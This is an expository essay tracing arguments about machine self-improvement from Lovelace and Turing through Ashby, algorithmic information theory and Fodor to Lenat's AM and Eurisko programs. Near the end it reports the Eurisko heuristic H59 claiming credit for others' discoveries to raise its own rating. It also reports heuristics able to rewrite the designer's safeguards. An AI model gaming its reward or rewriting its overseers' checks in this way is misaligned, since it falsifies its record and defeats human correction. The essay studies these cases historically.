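McCarthy never built the complete Advice Taker. He designed the programming language Lisp partly for experiments with it, and in 1964 Fischer Black, then a doctoral student at Harvard, wrote a program that could solve problems of the airport kind. Neither Lisp nor Black's program improved its own methods of improvement. In 2006 McCarthy still wanted systems that could reason about their own reasoning methods, but admitted that he had not been able to make specific proposals. The Advice Taker shows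 that the idea was hard to turn into a program. Nobody found out how far such a program would get, so it doesn't belong among the programs that learned for a while and then stopped.

### Minsky's diagnosis

Minsky examined the early learning programs in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), which Melanie Mitchell's *Symbols versus Cybernetics* describes as a status report on the field after four years. He saw a basic difficulty, which he called credit assignment. A complex task involves many decisions but often ends in a single success or failure, so the learner has to work out which decisions deserve the credit or blame.

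A learner might make 40 moves in a game and then find out only that it lost, even though 39 of the moves were sound and only move 23 was a blunder. A win-or-loss result carries at most one bit of information, but identifying one move out of 40 takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. If any combination of the moves may have been at fault, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. The crude solution is to lower the value of all 40 moves, including the 39 sound ones.

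Over many games the errors average out, because sound moves also occur in wins. The number of games needed depends on how much the move matters. Let *d* be the amount by which a bad move lowers a chance of winning that would otherwise be about one half. For this difference to be twice its standard error, a common test of whether an effect is more than luck, the learner needs roughly

*n* = 2/*d*²

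games with the move and as many without it. A blunder that lowers the chance from 50 to 40 per cent takes about 200 games of each kind. A slightly inferior move that lowers it from 50 to 48 per cent takes about 5,000 of each. This also assumes that the learner keeps returning to the same position, which seldom happens in the middle of a game.

Samuel's comparison of direct and look-ahead scores partly solves this problem by giving the program feedback at every move, so a 40-move game can yield 40 signals instead of one. However, those signals come from the program's own imperfect scores. Minsky also pointed to Newell's proposal to divide a task into goals and subgoals. A chess program with the subgoal of winning a pawn within five moves can learn from those moves even if it later loses the game, but it needs a source of good subgoals.

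Minsky's other main point was about the limits of hill-climbing, a common way to improve something by making a small change, keeping it if performance rises, and repeating. The method needs a slope to follow, but Minsky described search spaces that are mostly flat, where a small change usually makes no difference and occasionally makes a very large one. He called this the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest.

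A combination lock with four wheels of ten digits poses this kind of problem. It opens on only one of its 10,000 settings, and it stays shut whether three wheels are correct or none are. Trying the settings in order takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If the lock clicked whenever a wheel was in the right position, 40 attempts would always be enough. On the silent lock, someone who turns one wheel at a time at random does slightly worse than someone who spins all four, because small steps more often lead back to settings already tried.

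Minsky thought Friedberg's machine was in much the same position. Changing one instruction in a program rarely makes it slightly better, so the learner had little to guide its changes. Its credit system did not help. If the right answer is 1 half the time, a program that always gives 1 will be right in half its trials, and all its instructions will gain credit, including any that never run. Minsky therefore disagreed with the second paper's conclusion. He thought the modifications had only made the machine take larger steps, which brought it closer to random search, and he would not accept that the mechanism was learning until he saw a result better than chance. He thought credit for a working program should go to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, but Friedberg's learner rewarded instructions one by one.

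## Whether a machine can exceed what was put into it

Minsky's criticisms concerned how well a machine searches. An older objection, if it is sound, would make the quality of the search irrelevant, because a machine could never find anything that people hadn't already put into it. The argument goes like this:

1. A machine's program and input completely determine its output.
2. People supply the program and the input.
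3. Whatever the program and input determine is already contained in them.
4. So the output contains nothing that people did not supply.

A machine cannot exceed what was put into it by rewriting its own program, because the new program is just another output. Burck (1964) gave the popular version of this argument in *Fortune* magazine. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, he wrote that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it".

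### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The best-known version comes from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published her translation of a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She added long notes, which Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces. The last note begins by warning against exaggerating the engine's powers. Lovelace writes that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She adds that it can follow a mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any truths.

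Lovelace thought that people had to know only the series of operations beforehand, not the answers, and she suspected that much of the engine's value might lie there. Three astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients of the moon's motion and agreed exactly on only 101 of them, and she expected the engine to remove such errors. She worked out that three instruction cards, used repeatedly, would carry out 330 rounds of multiplying and subtracting to eliminate nine unknowns from ten equations. She also explained how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, an endless sequence used in many parts of mathematics, by using its earlier results to calculate the next one.

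On her account, a short list of orders can produce any number of results that nobody knew. She denied only that the engine could help devise the orders. That denial matters for a learning machine, which is supposed to improve its own methods.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines of Lovelace's time gave her no reason to believe they could learn. But he pointed out that this doesn't show they couldn't. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could have made it imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can learn, the engine could have learned too.

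He also considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had calculated what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. He blamed the objection on a fallacy he thought especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that when a mind learns a fact, it immediately knows all the consequences. Someone who assumes this will see no value in merely working out consequences.

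Turing gives a good example elsewhere in the article, a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one. He had supplied everything that determined the answers, but he could not have had them all in his head. Listing them at one every two seconds would take more than 600 million years.

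### Wiener against Samuel

Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) raised the possibility that a chess machine might defeat the designer of its program. By the end of the decade, Samuel's checkers program had beaten Samuel. The result became the centre of a dispute in the journal *Science* in 1960.

Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, opened the dispute in May 1960 with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

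Part of Wiener's case rests on speed. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand every machine they build, but understanding can take longer than the machine takes to act, just as a driver may see the wall too late to stop the car. The other part concerns learning, and his example is IBM's checkers programs. He admitted that these programs could consider only a rigid list of features. Even so, he wrote, people who had played against them found originality in the programs' tactics and in how they weighted their strategy.

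Wiener arranged policies in levels. The simplest machine scores moves by fixed weights. A machine on the next level revises the weights using its record of past games, and one on a higher level determines how much of that record is still relevant. He saw "no specific foreseeable limit" to the levels people could build, though he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. This is close to a claim of unlimited improvement, but in his account designers build each level, and he doesn't explain how a machine could add one by itself.

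Samuel answered in September. In the excerpt in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He says any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

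Samuel knew that a program could beat its author, so he and Wiener did not disagree about how well machines could play. He also did not expect computers to remain inferior to people at most things. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to belong to people, but he still accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

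They differed over what counts as putting something into a machine. Samuel had written the rules for adjusting the weights, so he considered the final weights to have come from the programmer, even though he could not have predicted them. His claim is true if "put in" is defined this broadly, but it then sets no limit on how well the machine can play.

His choice between magic and a mechanical will is also less of a dilemma than it looks, because many people accept that human actions follow from heredity, teaching and experience. Turing had asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. If such causes rule out originality, people are not original either, and a machine can lack originality without falling short of them.

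### Ashby's selector

In 1952, Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. Conant (1981) reprinted his paper in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* of *Mechanisms of Intelligence*. The chapter's introduction connects the question to the argument from design for the existence of God, which depends on the premise that a thing cannot show more design than its maker gave it. Ashby thought the premise false. If a random source proposes moves and a test keeps the ones that work, the machine takes in information from its games as well as from its designer, and in time it can show more design than the designer put in.

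Suppose a position in a game allows 30 moves. The designer prefers one that wins half the time, but another, which looks foolish, would win 60 per cent of the time. A machine that plays 200 games with each move, or 6,000 in all, will usually find the better one. The designer only has to instruct it to prefer moves that win more often, and it learns which move that is from the results of the games.

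Ashby developed the idea in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), arguing that producing answers is trivially easy and selecting the right ones is hard. An equation of 13 symbols, each chosen from 50 possible signs, takes about 73 bits to encode. By his calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce any given sequence of that length more than a hundred thousand times a second, but they also produce all the wrong equations. A child who learns mathematics produces fewer equations than before, because the child stops writing down false ones.

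He then turned to the critic who says that a device can select only what its designer made it to select. He suggested that medieval engineers must often have said that no machine could put out more work than a man put in. Yet a stoker with a shovel keeps a whole factory running, because burning coal releases far more energy than lifting it takes. Selection can also happen in two stages. Deciding which of two plumbers to call is a choice of one bit, and a secretary who then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a selection of 15.6 bits.

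Ashby treated this as amplification and concluded that machines of this kind "are not bounded by the powers of their designers". The comparison with the stoker is a good one, but the stoker's extra energy came from the coal, just as the secretary's extra 14.6 bits came from the telephone directory. Without a directory, or some other way to check numbers, the secretary would have to guess. The homeostat's gain came from a table of random numbers, which gave it some 300,000 combinations of settings. Its designer had not foreseen which combinations would bring its four needles back to the centre, and the machine found them by trial.

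A selector may take too long. If a solution has 1,000 parts and each part can take 100 values, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations. But if the machine can test each part separately, it needs at most 100,000 tests, or a little over a day at one a second. By Ashby's lower bound, identifying one combination in 10²⁰⁰⁰ takes at least about 6,640 yes-or-no answers, at one bit each, and these have to come from outside the selector.

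### Why no system changes its own organization

Ashby's *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) addressed the common opinion that a machine cannot be both strictly determinate and able to reorganize itself. The question interested him because the nervous system seemed to be both. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he argued that the opinion was right in one sense.

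The statistician Cosma Shalizi sets out the argument in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Ashby defines a system's organization as the rule that takes each present state to the next. To organize itself, a system would have to change this rule. But if the change depends on the system's own state, the full rule already includes it and so stays the same. If an outside input changes the rule, the system has not organized itself. Counting the source of that input as part of the system again gives a single rule that never changes.

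A badly wired heater can serve as an example. Under rule P, a cold room stays cold, a warm room becomes hot and a hot room stays hot. Under rule Q, the room becomes warm and stays warm. A heater whose only state is the room's temperature cannot move from P to Q, because P already determines what follows each temperature. It needs something else that can differ between two occasions when the room is warm, such as a switch. Let the switch start at P and move to Q whenever the room is cold or hot. The heater and the switch together have six states:

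| Temperature now | Switch now | Temperature next | Switch next |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | P | cold | Q |
| warm | P | hot | P |
| hot | P | hot | Q |
| cold | Q | warm | Q |
| warm | Q | warm | Q |
| hot | Q | warm | Q |

If the room starts warm with the switch at P, the temperatures that follow are hot, hot, warm, warm, and then warm for good. The six lines of the table never change, but an observer who can see only the thermometer finds that a warm room first leads to a hot one and later to a warm one, so the heater appears to have corrected itself. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby, who described such a change as one "from a bad way of behaving to a good" and concluded that "no machine can be self-organizing in this sense". A machine can appear to be so only when it is coupled to another machine.

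The table also illustrates the point about selection. The heater ends up warm with the switch at Q, whichever of its six states it starts in. Principia Cybernetica Web quotes Ashby complaining that he hears "ad nauseam" that a machine cannot select. He argues that every machine that settles into an equilibrium has selected that equilibrium.

Ashby's 1962 result is correct, but it limits self-improvement less than it seems to, because it depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The switch can sit in the same box as the heater, and most people would then say that the box had corrected itself. Shalizi likewise doubts that most people mean by self-organization what Ashby meant. Turing described the same situation, in which fixed rules alter short-lived ones.

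A fixed table does impose one limit, which is that a machine with a finite number of states and no input must eventually repeat itself. The heater does so within four steps. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so it can run for any practical length of time without repeating itself, and more memory would postpone the repetition further.

### The length of the shortest program

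Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s, makes the old objection exact. The algorithmic information of a text, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal computer print the text and stop. A million zeros contain very little, because the instruction to print 0 a million times is short. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one record in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

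Suppose that program *p*, given input *d*, prints *y*. One way to print *y* is to store *p* and *d* and add an instruction to run the first on the second. The shortest program for *y* cannot be longer than this one, so

*K*(*y*) ≤ *K*(*p*, *d*) + *c*,

where *K*(*p*, *d*) is the length of the shortest program that prints both *p* and *d*, and *c* is the length of the added instruction. The constant *c* is the same for every program and input. In terms of algorithmic information, then, a machine's output really does contain no more than its program and input, except for a small constant.

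The bound also covers self-modification. If a program rewrites itself a billion times without any input, the final version can be specified by the first version and the number one billion, which itself takes 30 bits to write. The rewrites together therefore add at most about 30 bits, plus a constant.

Whether this matters depends on what algorithmic information measures, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A program of 300 characters can print the first million digits of pi, so those digits contain at most 2,400 bits of algorithmic information, plus a constant. A million random digits would take about 3.3 million bits. By this measure, someone who already has the pi program gains no information by running it.

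A person who has a formula for pi still doesn't know the digits, and calculating them takes time. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 decimals in 1873, but only the first 527 were correct. His formula determined the correct digits, but this did not help him find his mistake. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a separate measure of what such a calculation adds, which he called logical depth. It is roughly the time it takes to print a text using the shortest program that produces it, or one nearly as short.

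A program can also be highly skilled while containing little algorithmic information. One that contained only the rules of checkers and an instruction to examine every line of play would play perfectly, and it would be much shorter than a program with Samuel's 53,000 stored positions. But checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and at a million a second the program would need about 16 million years to visit each one once. Since even perfect play requires so little information, improvement at checkers is limited by time rather than by the bound on information.

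Conversely, a machine can gain algorithmic information without getting better at anything, by tossing coins and storing the results.

The bound does limit what a machine can achieve at some tasks. Chaitin showed that a machine that has no input and proves only true statements can never prove that a particular text contains much more algorithmic information than the machine's own program. If it could, a short program could search the machine's proofs for the first such text and print it, and the text would contain less information than the machine had proved. Rewriting itself would not help the machine, because the original program determines all the later versions and their proofs. Such a machine therefore cannot answer every mathematical question, although it may still have endless others to work on.

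### What self-modification can do for prediction

Prediction is a harder case for a closed machine, because good predictions depend on facts about the world. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used this in a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that a machine might improve itself explosively. Benthall models the machine as an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule,

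*P*(*H* | *D*) = *P*(*D* | *H*) *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*).

Here *P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability the agent gives to hypothesis *H* before seeing the data *D*, and *P*(*H* | *D*) is the probability it gives *H* afterwards.

Such an agent can improve in four ways. It can calculate the rule more accurately, until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could have a better prior, but Benthall argues that it cannot choose one intelligently by itself, since the prior is by definition whatever the agent did not learn from data. Finally, it can obtain better data. Benthall sets no bound on this, but it requires the agent to interact with the world. He concludes that a machine can improve its predictions only up to a point by changing its own algorithms, after which it needs faster hardware and better data.

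For example, suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three times out of four, and the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. After seven heads in ten tosses, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 68 per cent that the coin is biased. A better algorithm can't learn any more from these ten tosses, so the agent has to toss the coin again to learn more.

The argument is sound for this agent, but real machines fall far short of it. To apply the rule exactly, an agent must know how probable every hypothesis makes the data, and calculating this may take most of the computation. With 100 possible causes, each present or absent, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. An agent checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Benthall's ideal agent knows all the consequences of its hypotheses at once, the assumption Turing called a fallacy. A real machine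 might improve its methods for a very long time before it ran out of things to learn from data it already had.

His claim about priors also holds only within a single problem. A machine that has examined a thousand coins can use what it learned from them to start with a better prior for the next one.

Benthall's second argument is about speed. If intelligence becomes harder to improve in proportion to how much of it a machine already has, then it grows at a roughly steady rate instead of exponentially. This counts against an intelligence explosion but not against unlimited improvement, because steady growth has no ceiling. Benthall did not consider his case decisive.

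### Fodor, Carey and the number words

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar objection about human learners in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He argued that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing it against examples. The learner has to state this hypothesis in concepts they already have. If the hypothesis is correct, it expresses the concept they were trying to learn, so they could already express that concept before learning it. Fodor concluded that learning cannot give anyone a richer language of thought than the one they started with.

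Suppose an experimenter uses the made-up word "dax" for green triangles. To work out what it means, a child must consider the hypothesis "green and triangular", which requires the concepts of green and of a triangle. The child learns which combination the word stands for, but could already think of that combination. Since few everyday words can be defined in simpler terms, Fodor concluded from this argument that most of the concepts they express must be innate, which most psychologists found incredible. He allowed that experience, or even a blow to the head, might cause someone to acquire a new concept, but he would not call this learning.

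The psychologist Susan Carey disagrees. Her article *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* begins with cases where learning creates "new representational resources" that are more powerful than the old ones. The concept of number, for example, at first covered only the positive integers and later included zero, fractions, negative numbers and irrational numbers such as pi.

Carey's main example is how children learn to count. A two-year-old may recite the words from "one" to "ten" without knowing what they mean. If asked for three toys, the child hands over a handful. Over many months, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three" and perhaps "four". Carey thinks that inborn abilities to keep track of a few objects at a time support these first steps but do not provide a concept of seven.

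The child then notices that the order of the words matches the order of set sizes. In the list, "three" comes directly after "two", and a set of three has one more object than a set of two. The child infers that each next word in the list stands for a set with one more object. Words that were only part of a rhyme now stand for exact numbers. In Carey's view, the list provides a structure that the child's earlier concepts did not contain, so the child does not choose this meaning from ready-made hypotheses.

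In 2006 the psychologists Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected that this inference doesn't lead to the natural numbers. What the child knows about small sets fits other systems equally well, including ones that repeat like the hours on a clock. If there were twelve number words, "one" might stand for sets of 1, 13 and 25. A child who has matched words only to sets of up to four has no evidence against this. Seeing a set of 13 with its own name would rule out that cycle, but not a longer one. To rule out every cycle, the child would have to assume that the numbers never loop back, which is a large part of the concept to be learned. Similarly, someone who has watched a computer counter run only from 0 to 200 can't tell that it will return to 0 after 255.

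The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence replied in 2008 that this is the ordinary problem of induction. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and people still learn from examples. The reply shows that Carey's account is no worse off than other accounts of learning. But it implies that the child must somehow prefer the straight line to the circle, a preference the examples do not provide. Fodor could add that a child who infers "the next word means one more" must already be able to think "next" and "one more". Carey describes a plausible way to reach the concept of seven, but she doesn't refute his claim that the child could already have expressed it.

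It is less clear that Fodor's conclusion sets a limit. Imagine a learner with 20 basic symbols and a concept that takes 12 of them to express. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ expressions of that length, too many to try. Suppose the concept consists of three parts of four symbols each, and each part proves useful by itself. The learner can find the parts among 480,000 candidates, name each part, and then find the right combination of three symbols among 12,167. The new names express nothing that the old symbols could not, but they let the learner find a concept it would otherwise never have found.

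How much Fodor's argument matters for a machine depends on the language the machine starts with. Samuel's program could express only weighted sums of 38 features, so it could not learn a rule that no such sum could express. A machine that starts with a universal programming language can already express every rule that a computer can follow. Learning doesn't give it a richer language, but it doesn't need one for those rules.

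### Counting the environment and computing time

A machine's program and input still determine its output, if "input" includes everything the machine receives: sensor readings, the results of its games, and any random numbers. But people do not supply all of this. Turing thought a billion bits would be enough for the imitation game. A camera that delivers a million bits a second supplies that many in under 17 minutes, and nobody has to write them. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster similarly argued that organisms organize themselves only together with their environments.

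Random numbers are a poor substitute for information from the world. A machine that guesses twenty unknown binary digits at random gets them all right about once in a million attempts, and it needs a test to identify the successful attempt. Ashby's selector therefore depends as much on the quality of its test as on its supply of proposals.

The premise that the program and input already contain the output holds for algorithmic information, but it leaves out computing time. A closed machine can use that time to turn what it has into something nobody had before. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. How far a closed machine can improve this way depends on the task. Checkers has a best possible level of play, so a machine that reaches it cannot improve further. Arithmetic has infinitely many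 theorems, so a machine that began with only the axioms could keep proving new theorems for as long as it had time and memory. But it could not work out the population of Brazil, because the axioms are compatible with many different populations.

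## Why the discovery programs AM and Eurisko stopped discovering

A machine can keep proving theorems from the axioms of arithmetic, but most of them will be as dull as 7 + 5 = 12. Mathematicians also have to find ideas worth studying, and in the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, wrote a program called AM to do this. AM made up concepts, collected examples of them and proposed conjectures, but did not prove them. Within an hour of computing it got from sets to prime numbers, and then its results deteriorated. AM and its successor Eurisko, which also stalled, are the usual examples in discussions of the bootstrap fallacy.

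### How AM chose its next task

Lenat (1976) describes AM, a program that started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality. Each concept was a frame, a record with named slots for information such as its definition, examples, generalizations and estimated worth. There were about 25 kinds of slot, and most slots were empty at the start. AM filled slots and created new concepts, which came with empty slots of their own. With a couple of hundred concepts, it had around 4,000 possible tasks at any moment. Each task took about 18 seconds of processor time, so AM could complete only about 200 in an hour.

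To choose among them, AM had about 250 heuristics (an appendix lists 242). Some filled slots, some created concepts, and others proposed tasks and gave reasons for them. For example, when AM had found very few examples of a concept, one rule proposed generalizing it, on the grounds that a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting.

The proposed tasks went onto a list called the agenda, which AM kept in order of priority. Apart from scaling, the formula was

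priority = √(*R*₁² + *R*₂² + …) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*),

where each *R* is the rating of one reason for the task, and *A*, *F* and *C* are the worth of the action, the slot and the concept. In Lenat's example, the task of finding examples of sets has three reasons, rated 100, 100 and 200. The square root comes to about 245, so several weak reasons count for less than their sum. AM carried out the task at the top of the agenda, which usually put new tasks on the list, and then took the next. The priority also determined how much time and memory a task could use.

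### From sets to prime numbers

The route to prime numbers started with equality. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few, so the rule about rare examples led AM to try a more general version of equality. A program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match and then repeating the test on the remainders. Without the check on the items, it tests only whether the lists run out together. AM's generalization had this effect, giving the program the concept of equal length.

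AM now had a strict relation, equality, and a looser one, having the same length. It used a heuristic called Canonize to look for a way to rewrite lists so that two lists had the same length exactly when their rewritten versions were equal. AM did this by replacing every item with the same token, T, so that (A B C) and (dog cat hen) both became (T T T). Lenat named these collections of Ts "numbers".

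Old operations could then be used for arithmetic. Joining (T T) and (T T T) gives five Ts, which is addition. Replacing each T in (T T) with (T T T) and then removing the inner brackets gives six Ts, which is multiplication. AM also reached multiplication in three other ways, including repeated addition, and this coincidence raised multiplication's worth.

Another heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. In task 65 AM found the divisors of 26 numbers. Task 66 examined extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. AM found no number with 0 divisors, and only the number 1 had 1 divisor. It found 24 numbers with 2 divisors, which are the primes, and 11 with 3. All 11 were perfect squares, and in the next task AM found that their square roots had 2 divisors each. AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand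 and raised the worth of the two-divisor numbers from 100 to 600. The user then typed in the name "Primes".

AM then listed the ways to write 12 as a product (12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3). It drew 13 conjectures from the list and tested them on other numbers. Two survived, one of them that every number has a factorization made up only of primes. In task 80 AM conjectured that each number above 1 has only one such factorization, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It also applied the same methods to sums and reached Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM labelled Goldbach's conjecture cute but useless, because the conjecture is about addition and a heuristic had marked primes as relevant to multiplication and division.

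### Where AM ran down

A typical run ended with about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. By itself, AM discovered no mathematics new to humanity, though its work on numbers with unusually many divisors prompted Lenat to study them further.

By task 106, AM was printing a warning that no task on its agenda scored above 200 out of 1,000. It defined exponentiation but found no obvious properties for it, and it never mastered remainders or the relation "greater than". It picked out the numbers that have no whole square root, but never came close to discovering fractions.

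The runs ended because memory ran out, but Lenat reports that AM was already getting worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. More memory would probably have let it produce more poor concepts.

Lenat also ran experiments to see what AM's progress depended on. When he gave all the starting concepts the same worth, AM made much the same discoveries but took about three times as long. Picking tasks at random from the top 20 also slowed it by a factor of about three. Picking at random from an agenda that kept every task ever proposed, with the starting worths also made equal, slowed it at least a hundredfold. When he removed the concept of equality, AM never rediscovered it and never reached numbers in the usual way, by comparing sizes. AM's progress therefore depended little on the exact ratings, but heavily on the ordering of tasks and on at least one of the concepts Lenat had supplied.

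### Eurisko

At first Lenat blamed AM's heuristics. Rules that worked for sets gave poor guidance in number theory, and AM had difficulty making better ones. He wrote in his thesis that heuristics are often "merely compiled hindsight", which a program lacks when it enters a new field.

Lenat's remedy was Eurisko, which he conceived in 1976. He explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that each heuristic in the program was a concept with its own slots, so heuristics could examine and change other heuristics. This was an attempt at recursive self-improvement, since a better heuristic could help the program find still better ones.

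In one case, a heuristic had succeeded many times, so another heuristic prompted Eurisko to generalize it. Eurisko replaced an "and" in the first heuristic's conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and made several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After a trial period, it kept one that forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and a variant of another.

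Eurisko could also modify its control loop, which selected topics, tasks and rules. Lenat designed it this way so that the program could improve the loop, but he reports that its attempts always resulted in bugs. It did slightly better with its other code, where it replaced a slow equality test with a faster, stricter one wherever it could. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements introduced errors.

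### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Players had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which allows about 10⁵⁰ designs per ship. A fleet could contain up to 100 ships. The fleet designs usually decided the battles, so tactics hardly mattered.

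Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new one, and looked for rules that would have favoured the winner. Each simulated battle took 2 to 30 minutes. The changes were random at first, but the rules it extracted soon guided them. One rule was to choose solutions that were nearly extreme.

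After some 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missile weapons. Nearly all the other players brought about twenty large ships with one enormous weapon each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire reduced the enemy from 20 ships to 15 and Eurisko's fleet from 96 to 81. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

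The fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organizers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used. For the 1982 tournament, Eurisko designed a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships, which also won.

Lenat played a large part in the win. Every morning, after about twelve hours of machine time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone. The split is only his impression, since he reports no run without the culling for comparison. Because he intervened daily, the tournaments are evidence of what he and the program achieved together, and don't show that Eurisko could keep improving by itself.

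The discoveries also depended on the details of the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat accepted that the program had found few principles of real naval design. He similarly argued that a program that experiments only in a Newtonian simulation might rediscover Newton's laws but could not arrive at Einstein's.

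### The heuristic that took the credit

Eurisko gave each heuristic a worth of up to 1,000, based partly on the discoveries it had contributed to. One of the first heuristics the program made, H59, quickly rose to 999. Lenat excitedly watched it to see what was so good about it, and found that whenever any heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

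This was hard to prevent because heuristics could change Eurisko's code, including any safeguards Lenat added there. He finally stopped the trick by making a small part of the code impossible for the program to change, but then only he could improve that part. Other self-improving systems also face the problem of how to check their own improvements.

A second bug arose when Eurisko produced a heuristic that called for eliminating all machine-made heuristics. This heuristic was among the first that Eurisko eliminated, which fixed the bug.

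### Was the lack of new heuristics to blame?

If AM stalled because it couldn't find new heuristics, a program that could find them should have gone much further. Lenat tested this by giving Eurisko the set theory AM had started with, and later some number theory. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was to find a fast algorithm for an inverse function before using that function at all.

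Eurisko could find new heuristics, but it found no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory, and many of its mathematical results repeated AM's. The ability to find new heuristics was therefore not enough to keep the program making discoveries.

Lenat suggested two reasons why Eurisko discovered nothing new in elementary mathematics. One was that the field was too well explored to have much left to find, and the other was that he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. The second fits the result better, because Eurisko also failed to rediscover things that mathematicians already knew but the program didn't.

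### Short Lisp programs and long ones

By 1983 Lenat thought that AM had worked for a reason he hadn't appreciated. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which he wrote with John Seely Brown of Xerox, presents this explanation and reconsiders the earlier view that AM's limit lay in its heuristics. AM defined each concept by a short program in McCarthy's language Lisp and made new concepts by modifying these programs. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a sensible definition often yields another sensible definition.

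The definition of a set of sets, for example, checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places and get lists of lists, a meaningful concept, without understanding sets or lists.

As AM built concepts out of earlier ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to them seldom made sense. Longer definitions can quickly become harder to change. Suppose a new part has an 80 per cent chance of fitting each of the other parts of a definition. It fits both other parts of a three-part definition 64 per cent of the time, but if a definition has thirty parts that all depend on one another, it fits the other 29 only about once in 650 attempts.

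The explanation predicts that modifying code will produce useful results more often when the code is shorter and more specialized, and this happened with Lenat's heuristics. At first he wrote each heuristic as two large pieces of Lisp, an "if" part and a "then" part, some of them over a page long. When heuristics modified each other in this form, the results were terrible "time after time". Over six years he divided the two parts among dozens of specialized slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. The same kinds of modification then often produced useful heuristics.

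The evidence isn't conclusive, because Lenat changed other things during those years and was choosing the slots to suit the job. The match with Lisp doesn't fully explain AM's early success either, since AM slowed at least a hundredfold when Lenat made it pick tasks at random, even though it used the same Lisp definitions. But this account is still the best-supported explanation of why AM's success faded, because it explains both the early success and the decline.

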